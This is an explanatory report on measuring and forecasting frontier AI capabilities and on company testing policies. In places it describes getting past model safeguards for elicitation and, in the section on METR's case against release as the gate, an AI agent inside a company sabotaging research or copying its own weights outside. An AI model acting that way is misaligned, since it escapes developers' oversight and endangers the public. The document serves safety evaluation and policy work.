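Evaluators limit how many tokens a model may use on each task, to keep tests affordable and comparable. Until late 2025 the limit made little difference, because models soon got stuck. In March 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular reported that this had changed for hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

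The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. In the institute's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is roughly five percentage points per doubling, so each further five points takes twice as many tokens as the last five. Even so, the average run with a 50-million-token limit cost only about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular recommends also reporting the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If 40 attempts at $10 each produce two successful break-ins, the success rate is only 5%, but the cost per break-in is $200.

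McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended the work to other fields. They let models submit answers repeatedly and, when a conversation grew too long, replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model. The table gives the average gain from exceeding the upper end of the usual budget.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain (percentage points) |
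|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Extra tokens raised scores only slightly on the two software tests because their usual token limits are already high. They hardly helped on HealthBench either, even though its limit is low. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. On a separate set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

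The scoring was generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. In half the runs, the researchers also told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Unlike a student taking an exam, an attacker often gets such feedback, because a stolen password either opens the account or fails. Large budgets are therefore more realistic in tests of hacking than in tests of medical advice.

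The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Evaluators often summarise a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes with a given reliability. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, uses a reliability of 80% on hacking tasks. The best models had a horizon of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A horizon that doubled every five months at the smaller budget would double about every three months at the larger one.

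A fixed token limit cuts off long tasks first. In the institute's data, a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. The 32-step network attack described earlier would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, every model would have failed, and the testers could not have told a model that lacked the skill from one that ran out of tokens.

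### Many models and many attempts

In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured how well users could do with existing models by always choosing the right one. They collected ten answers per question from each of 21 models on 16 benchmarks. If a user always knew in advance which model was most likely to answer a question correctly, the error rate would be 54% lower on average than the best single model's. It would be 82% lower if all 21 models answered ten times and a perfect judge picked out any correct answer.

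The paper's subtitle, "Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance", overstates this result. The percentages are averages over the 16 benchmarks, so a test on which the best model scored 97% counts as much as one on which it scored 36%. Average accuracy rose from 82.4% to 88.8% with the right choice of model, which removes 36% of the average error, and to 95.2% with ten attempts and the judge, which removes 73%. The judge is also hypothetical and assumed to cost nothing, while the ten attempts from every model raise the average cost of a question from 17 cents to more than $9. On a multiple-choice test, 210 attempts would include the right answer even if the models were mostly guessing.

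These figures combine results from 21 models, so none of them measures the elicitation gap of a single model. They are still relevant to security because an attacker can also use several models. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where software checks whether a task has succeeded, the best single model scored 40.8% and the whole group, with ten attempts each, scored 74.2%. A developer that tests its model alone will not see what it adds to such a group.

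### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Better elicitation can also be cheaper. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. Scores depend on how many moves a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran all models on one simple harness (scaffold) to compare them fairly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8% on that harness. This puzzled the model's developers, because it had solved open problems in mathematics.

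OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two causes of a model's low score, which developers found by reading records of its games. The test harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When the developers kept the reasoning and replaced old moves with a summary, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

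ARC Prize has since reported results with both its standard harness and an adapted one that has these two features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives best scores of 62.7% on the standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% on the adapted one, at a cost of $19,000. Even at its lowest reasoning setting, the model scored 96.7% with the adapted harness, so memory mattered far more than the amount of reasoning on this test. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported. That run used the adapted harness, and ARC Prize measured 70.3% on the standard one.

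The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* separates the harness from the model too sharply. The adapted harness lets the model keep its own thoughts, as it can in OpenAI's products, and contains no solutions to the games. If capability means what a model can do when well equipped, the score of 100% is closer to GPT-6.2 Astra's capability on these games. The score of 70.3% is more useful for comparing it with other companies' models under equal conditions.

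Mixing the two kinds of score can exaggerate a jump. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8% with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% gives a rise of 92 points in about two months. On the standard harness alone, the rise was 55 points, which is still very large.

Outsiders can also find such improvements. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reported a score of 99.95% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, up from an earlier 30.16%. The new figure is Strands Agents' own, but anyone can download the harness, and Anthropic did not have to change the model.

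### A sound elicitation protocol

No official standard for elicitation follows from these experiments, but they support a fairly definite procedure:

1. Decide which users the test should represent, and how much money, skill and access they have. A user who can fine-tune a model is more dangerous than one who can only type prompts.
2. Test a version without safeguards, or break the safeguards first. Otherwise a refusal may look like a lack of ability.
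3. Divide the tasks into two groups. Use one to develop prompts and scaffolds, and keep the other for the final measurement.
4. Give the model the tools and memory that it has in real products, and try the best public scaffolds as well.
5. Fine-tune the model on expert solutions, and use a password-locked model as a positive control.
6. Make several attempts at each task, and raise the token budget until the success rate stops rising or the money runs out.
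7. Read the records of failed attempts, to separate tasks that the model could not do from those that a lost memory, a broken tool or a time limit prevented.

The separation in the third step protects against the opposite error, overestimating a model's ability, which the AI Security Institute warns will happen if testers tune a scaffold on the same tasks they use for measurement. To save time, the institute starts with automated tests that take a few days and moves on to more thorough ones, lasting up to several weeks, if the first results are surprising. If the quick tests miss an ability, however, nothing prompts the longer investigation.

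A report should state the test conditions along with the score. For example, AISI says that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble the tasks in AISI's collection. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the full curve of success rate against tokens, and comparing old and new models over the same range. If the curve is still rising at the token limit, readers need to know that the test ended while the model was still improving. The report should also give the model version, the scaffold, the number of attempts, and any feedback or fine-tuning.

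### A lower bound with a date

A score is a lower bound on capability, and it should be reported with a date because the methods and prices available to users change while the weights stay the same. A run that costs $1,000 today may be too expensive for most criminals, but it will cost $100 if token prices fall by 90%. A new scaffold can have the same effect overnight. The old score is still an accurate record of the test, but it becomes a worse guide to what people can do with the model.

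Davidson and colleagues propose a safety buffer, in which developers apply stronger safeguards before a model's measured ability reaches the level they consider dangerous. The right size for the buffer is uncertain because nobody knows what methods people will invent or how well they will combine. Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards for any model that can complete ten-hour hacking tasks. In the hacking tests, one of the best models of mid-2026 would have measured about two hours with the small token budget and 14 hours with the large one. Even if a buffer had lowered the limit to five hours, the model would have stayed below it in the test with the small budget.

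## Attempts to predict new abilities, 2023–2026

Developers would know better how large a safety buffer to leave if they could forecast their next model's abilities. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes OpenAI's attempt to do this with GPT-4. Researchers fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, they used the law to predict the model's final loss, and the prediction was very accurate.

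They also forecast an ability. HumanEval is a set of Python programming problems, and the researchers extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing, using the law

−(average of ln r) = αC^(−k)

Here r is the share of attempts that solve a given problem, C is the computing used in training, and α and k are constants fitted to the small models. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts for as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, so even rare successes by small models are informative. If each tenfold increase in computing halved the left-hand side, a typical success rate of 1% would rise to 10%, 32% and 56% in three steps. This would look like a leap to someone who saw only the success rates, even though the law is smooth.

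The researchers set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded their forecasts before training ended. The forecasts were close for every group except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. But the law covers only problems that every small model solved at least once in many attempts. Problems that the small models never solve have no success rate to extrapolate, and they are the most likely to produce a surprise.

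Trends can also reverse. Hindsight Neglect is a task from a contest to find tests on which larger models do worse. Models must judge whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, when a good bet has lost or a bad one has won. OpenAI's earlier models got worse at this as they grew. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted that it would fail.

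Multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast for a different reason. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the difficulty to the probabilities that models give to wrong answers. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 40% scores a point if the three others get 20% each, but not if one of them gets 50%. To predict the score, a forecaster also has to know how the probabilities of the wrong options change with scale.

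### Scores on ordinary tests as a guide to harder ones

Most researchers cannot afford to train a series of models, and a series of three to five gives few points for fitting a curve. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead collected the scores of 77 existing models from 21 families on common tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

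Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others. Principal component analysis, a statistical method that replaces many correlated scores with a few weighted sums, showed how strong this tendency is. One sum, which the researchers interpreted as general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. Adding a second for reasoning and a third for programming brought the total to about 97%. The forecast then uses two equations, slightly simplified here:

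S = θ ln C + ν

success rate = σ(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + b)

The first equation relates each ability score S to training compute C within one family of models. The constants θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more ability from the same compute. The second equation converts the three ability scores into a success rate on a harder task. It uses the same weights for every family, so all the models can be placed on one curve.

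Ruan and colleagues chose four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent: subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They fitted curves to the results of the 47 weaker models and used them to predict how the 30 stronger ones would perform. Performance on all four tasks followed a smooth S-shaped curve, and the predictions were much more accurate than those based on compute alone. The researchers published their curves in May 2024, and the curves still fit when they checked them that September against 20 models released since then, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

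They also predicted how well models would work as agents, but that evidence is thinner because they held back only the top tenth of the models to test the predictions. That left GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one agent benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other.

The method needs some models that already do slightly better than chance on the harder task. It predicts what a model with given test scores can do, but not when anyone will build such a model. The 97% figure refers to variation on ordinary tests. A developer that trained a model heavily on one unusual skill could produce abilities far above what the curve predicts, and the model's general scores would not show it.

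### Fine-tuning a small model to see an ability early

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took on the harder case, in which every existing model performs at chance level. They noticed that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning examples make it appear in weaker models still. They described a model's score with a line that is flat and then bends upward:

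score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's loss in pre-training, B is the chance score, A is the slope after the bend, and E is the loss at which the ability starts to appear. A second equation describes how E moves with the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k(ln D)^α + c

The researchers fine-tuned snapshots of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data and fitted both equations together. They then reduced D, the amount of fine-tuning data, to the few examples that fit in a prompt, to predict the loss at which a model would acquire the ability without fine-tuning. They used models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which they had left out of the fit, to find where the ability actually appeared.

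The forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true point on all four tests (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). To see how early they could have made the forecast, the researchers removed the later snapshots one by one until it failed.

| Test | Computing needed for the ability, as a multiple of the computing behind the earliest successful forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU (examination questions) | 4.3 |
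| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9 |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 |

If a developer trains each new generation with four times the computing of the last, this gives at most one generation of warning. Snell and colleagues compare this fourfold range with the thousandfold range of OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, which concerned an ability that small models already showed. The comparison gives an idea of how much harder it is to predict an ability that smaller models don't yet show.

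A prediction error of 0.1 nats can also mean a large error in model size. The researchers applied the method to APPS, a hard programming test on which no version of LLaMA 2 solved more than 0.16% of the problems at the first attempt. They predicted that the ability would most likely appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. That point is only 0.15 nats beyond the largest LLaMA 2, which has 70 billion parameters, so an error of 0.1 nats could make the predicted model size wrong by a factor of two or more. There was no larger LLaMA 2 to test the prediction on.

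A developer who wants to use the method on a dangerous ability must name the ability, write a test for it and collect several hundred worked examples. Snell and colleagues expect fine-tuning to help less with agents, which have to combine many skills.

### Rare behaviour at large scale

Some surprises come from an increase in users rather than a change in the model. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of a system that passed every trial, but it treats a near miss and a safe answer alike. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) got more information from a test with no failures by measuring how close each query came to producing a harmful answer. Researchers can calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer from the model's token probabilities, without waiting for that answer to occur.

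The method uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. The researchers convert this probability, p, into a score for each query, ψ = −ln(−ln p). For many kinds of distribution, the highest score among n queries grows linearly with ln n. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

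In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries has a probability p of one in a million of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in queries therefore multiplies −ln p by two thirds, and the remaining rows follow from the line.

| Number of queries | Chance that the worst one produces a harmful answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
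| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

A tester who drew one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no harm at all.

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They applied an extreme-value method to 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but some misses were so large that the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. A simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution of scores had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. A smaller and more realistic experiment drew hundreds of answers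 per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those with useful instructions, and its average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

A tenfold error matters less here than elsewhere, since the choice is often between a risk of one in a billion and one in a thousand. A larger weakness, which the method shares with the rule of three, is that real queries, especially those of attackers, may not resemble the ones in the test. The experiments also went no more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, whereas popular models answer billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation with real queries after release, which would correct the forecast as use changes. The method applies to one finished model and one named behaviour, so its forecasts don't cover the next model.

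### Time horizons and capability indexes

Other forecasters follow the whole field and extend the trend. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, popularised the time horizon as a measure. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits an S-shaped curve:

probability of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR first estimated that h had doubled about every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. Among more recent models, it has doubled about every three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

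A forecast that starts from a 12-hour horizon reaches 40 hours in a year at the slower of these two rates and in six months at the faster one. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that when the best model reached 12 hours, it was close to the limit of METR's task collection, because long tasks are expensive to write and time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in November that measurement was becoming more difficult (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

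An index avoids dependence on one set of tasks. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index using the formula from educational testing described earlier, σ(a(θ − b)). The calculation estimates each model's ability θ and each benchmark's difficulty b together, which allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150.

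Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined this index, METR's time horizons, a mathematics index and a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked which best predicted the following six months. On the first three measures, two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep.

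A forecaster in early 2024 could not have used the second line, because there were no reasoning models to fit it to. Extending the existing trend would have missed both the jump and the change of slope. Several other accelerating curves fitted well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no tools, or because it had only about a year of data from before the change. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress in other fields may have been slower.

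### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes internal results. To look for acceleration, the company divides the slope of the recent trend by the slope of the earlier one. If the index rose by 10 points a year before some date and by 20 points a year after it, the slope ratio is 2.

Anthropic's estimates of the ratio for Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, all of which indicate acceleration. The error bars were wide because few benchmarks were still hard enough for the model. Under the formula with a = 1, a model four units above a test's difficulty answers 98.2% of the questions correctly, and a model five units above answers 99.3%. On a 100-question test, that is a difference of about one question, which could be luck even though the second model is a full unit better.

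A single model is also weak evidence of a new slope. A much larger training run could produce a one-off jump, after which progress returns to its old rate. Anthropic may also tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks, which would raise their scores on its own index compared with Epoch AI's independent evaluations.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 examining whether Anthropic's progress had sped up. Its staff saw internal data on unreleased models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

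The public evidence rests largely on Anthropic's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the slope ratio as 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same data produced ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

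Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are compatible with a single step up at Mythos and no other change of pace. That reading no longer fits when unreleased internal models are included. An outsider who tracks only released models would therefore notice an acceleration late.

METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, though it was very unsure of the figure. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the change, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the coming year. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

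Few experts had forecast the result. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating research. The public version said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*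 (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its May review of the February risk report, METR (2026) had found that a staff survey on the usefulness of AI gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small.

A factor of 1.97 is not measurably different from a factor of 2 when the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. With a threshold at exactly 2, a developer could therefore use the same data to report that it had or had not met the threshold. Anthropic's policy partly avoids this problem because its threshold for AI-accelerated progress applies whether the company observes the speed-up or expects it. On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based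 this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

### Averages, trends and dates

Forecasts have worked best for quantities that average over many tasks. Loss is the most predictable, followed by success rates on sets of problems that small models sometimes solve. Trends in an index or a time horizon are useful for forecasting some months ahead, unless someone introduces a new way of training models.

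No method has yet predicted both which dangerous ability will appear and when. Ruan, Snell and Jones and their colleagues all start from a task or behaviour that someone has already chosen to measure, so their methods would not have led the makers of GPT-3 to look for an ability they had not thought of. Even when the ability is known, an uncertain trend makes the date uncertain. If a model needs ten more index points to carry out some attack, and the old trend was ten points a year, it would take about 11 months at METR's lowest slope ratio, 1.1, and about four months at the highest, 2.9. If the attack also depends on one missing skill, as in the 32-step network attack, it could become possible well before or after the index reaches the expected level.

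The forecasters' reliability is also hard to judge. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that the field has few forecasts with known outcomes, so nobody can establish how often a stated 80% chance comes true. They add that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, so the record ends just as it becomes long enough to be useful. They consider annual assessments too slow if powerful abilities arrive in the late 2020s, and recommend following several indicators in real time with systems that can detect a break in a trend as well as extend it.

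## Testing before release becomes company policy, 2023–2026

Developers needed rules for testing their models long before anyone could forecast a dangerous ability. They settled on conditional promises to apply stronger safeguards or stop if a model proved able to do something dangerous. Such a promise works only if the company tests often enough to notice when a model has gained that ability. Anthropic (2023) published the first of these policies in September of that year. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve that had published theirs by March 2025.

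### The first three policies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Anthropic put its models at level 2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. The definition included whatever the model could do after fine-tuning or other improvements that cost less than 1% as much as training it. Anthropic promised to tighten security before training a level 3 model, to have leading experts try to misuse it before deployment, and to pause if it wasn't ready to proceed safely.

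OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set four grades of risk, from low to critical, for hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. In hacking, a model that more than doubled the speed of skilled attackers on key tasks would be "medium". One that could develop valuable attacks on well-defended targets without human help would be "high". OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place, but it could keep developing a model whose risk with safeguards was high, though not critical.

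Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defined "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some identified route. "Early warning" tests were meant to flag a model before it reached one of these levels.

All three companies planned to test repeatedly. They set the intervals between tests in effective compute, a measure that combines the amount of computing a developer uses with the efficiency of its methods. A developer that doubles its computing and halves the amount needed for a given result raises its effective compute fourfold. Anthropic promised new tests after every fourfold increase, including in the middle of a training run, and Google DeepMind aimed for every sixfold increase. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's plan to test at every doubling during training. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also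 set a three-month interval to catch improvements from fine-tuning that need little computing.

Companies could also revise an earlier judgement because of the tests. If Anthropic found it had underestimated a model already in use, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. If a model passed the next safety level during training, Anthropic would secure the weights and consider deleting them. But many of the policies' requirements were still tied to release. OpenAI's limit was stricter for release than for development, and Anthropic had experts attack its safeguards before deployment.

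### How large a buffer has to be

If a measured ability doubles every d months and the developer tests every g months, the ability grows by a factor of 2^(g/d) between tests. For example, if it doubles every four months and the tests are six months apart, it grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

| Doubling time of the ability | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
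| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |

METR first estimated that the length of software tasks AI models can complete doubles every seven months. The AI Security Institute's figure for hacking tasks, with a large token budget, was roughly three months.

The worst case is a model that scores just below the warning level at one test. To catch its successor in time, the developer has to set the warning level at the dangerous level divided by the factor by which ability grows between tests. If the danger begins with hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and ability doubles every four months, a developer that tests every six months needs a warning level of about 14 hours.

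Testing and building safeguards also take time. If the tests take one month and the safeguards three, and the company keeps improving its models meanwhile, the ability grows 5.7-fold over ten months, which lowers the warning level to seven hours. Poor elicitation lowers it further. If a larger token budget made the same sevenfold difference here as in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, a developer that tested with the small budget would need a warning level of about one hour.

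A buffer this large can make a developer pay for safeguards long before it needs them. If the ability doubled every seven months instead of every four, the same warning would come more than 17 months before the danger.

Anthropic made its buffer larger than its testing interval so that training could continue during the tests. The warning was meant to come at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that just missed the warning at one test would have four times as much effective compute by the next. It would then be at two-thirds of the dangerous level, leaving room for another 1.5-fold increase. In a training run that uses compute at a steady rate, the model might reach the warning level on day 15, the next test on day 60 and the dangerous level on day 90, so the testers would have 30 days to finish. Google DeepMind's interval and minimum buffer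 were both sixfold, so a model that just missed its warning could be at the dangerous level when the next test began.

These calculations assume that the dangerous ability grows smoothly. Anthropic proposed to track effective compute through measures such as the loss, which falls smoothly even when a skill appears suddenly. A sixfold buffer is therefore reliable only if testers know how the skill depends on compute. A new scaffold could also use up the whole buffer at once. Davidson and colleagues estimated that one agent scaffold improved results on a programming test by more than a tenfold increase in training compute would.

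### Anthropic's first year of testing

Anthropic's log of policy updates (2026) includes an October 2024 review of how well the company had followed its own rules. The company had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation methods, such as step-by-step prompting or choosing the best of several answers. In one field, the testers had not designed their tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because they had no method that could predict it with confidence. Anthropic judged the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. This is weak reassurance, since a buffer is needed most when abilities improve suddenly.

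Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the fourfold compute trigger, extended the time limit to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. Instead, the company would informally forecast how much test results might improve before the next full round. It measured improvements from elicitation in calendar time because it had no better measure. The company later explained that the three-month limit had forced teams to test more often but less thoroughly.

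Readers can use the table to judge this trade-off. At a four-month doubling time, adding three months between tests allows 1.7 times as much growth. The longer gap is justified if it helps testers draw out at least 1.7 times as much ability, which is plausible given the sevenfold effect of token budgets. Dropping the fixed buffer is harder to defend, because a longer gap needs a larger buffer.

The new version also required Anthropic to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold, so an unclear result would lead to stronger safeguards.

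### METR's case against release as the gate

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that safety policies should not centre on testing before release. It compared such testing with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which suit products that mainly endanger their customers. A powerful AI model can harm the public before release. Thieves can steal its weights, and employees can misuse it. An AI agent working inside the company may also pursue unintended goals, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers, and it could start doing so during training.

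A company can take a model off the market or forbid its staff to use it, which ends the risk from that use, but the weights remain worth stealing as long as they exist. METR therefore compared AI developers with laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which must have strong security long before they have a product. It asked companies to forecast a model's abilities before training, to test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use at the latest, and to disclose how they manage the risks of unreleased models.

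METR cited OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies as examples of the focus on release. This was a little unfair, as OpenAI had planned tests during training and Google DeepMind had promised that no model would reach a critical level without suitable security. But testing every so often during training doesn't by itself prevent staff from using a model between tests.

The best reply is that release exposes a model to far more people than any earlier step. If one user in 100,000 would try to do serious harm with it, a company with 2,000 employees would have about a 2% chance of employing such a person, while ten million customers would include about 100. Publishing the weights is a bigger step because the company cannot take them back.

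Release is also the step outsiders can see most easily. It has a date, and developers often publish test results with it, so researchers and journalists can compare the decision to release with the evidence. When a company lets its staff use a new model, outsiders may never find out.

METR accepts much of this and considers tests before release probably necessary. The reply is strongest for misuse by customers and weakest for theft and autonomous action. The number of users hardly matters in those cases, because one thief with the weights, or one agent with access to a company's systems, could do great damage. These dangers require an earlier test as well as the one at release. Outsiders cannot see internal use, so they also need the disclosures METR asked for.

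### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

Three months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) expanded its scope to include some internal use and replaced the four grades with two thresholds. A model with "high" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI also stopped judging safeguards by repeating its capability tests on the protected model, a method it now called flawed. This made the policy clearer, because OpenAI now assessed a model's capabilities and the effectiveness of its safeguards separately, with a report on each.

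OpenAI now treated any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, and promised to watch for new methods and revise its tests as needed. However, the new framework has no fixed interval between tests, in computing or in months. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not cover. OpenAI's examples are:

- every new frontier model that it plans to release
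- any agent, including important ones used only inside the company, that substantially extends what AI can do
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as access to fine-tuning or to the weights
- a minor update or a smaller copy of a model that brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability.

These triggers match the causes of change better than a fixed interval does. A company that opens a model to fine-tuning in the second month shouldn't wait until the sixth to test it again. But the last trigger is partly circular, because a company can discover an unexpected gain only through some form of testing. A fixed interval avoids this problem by requiring a test even when nobody suspects a gain.

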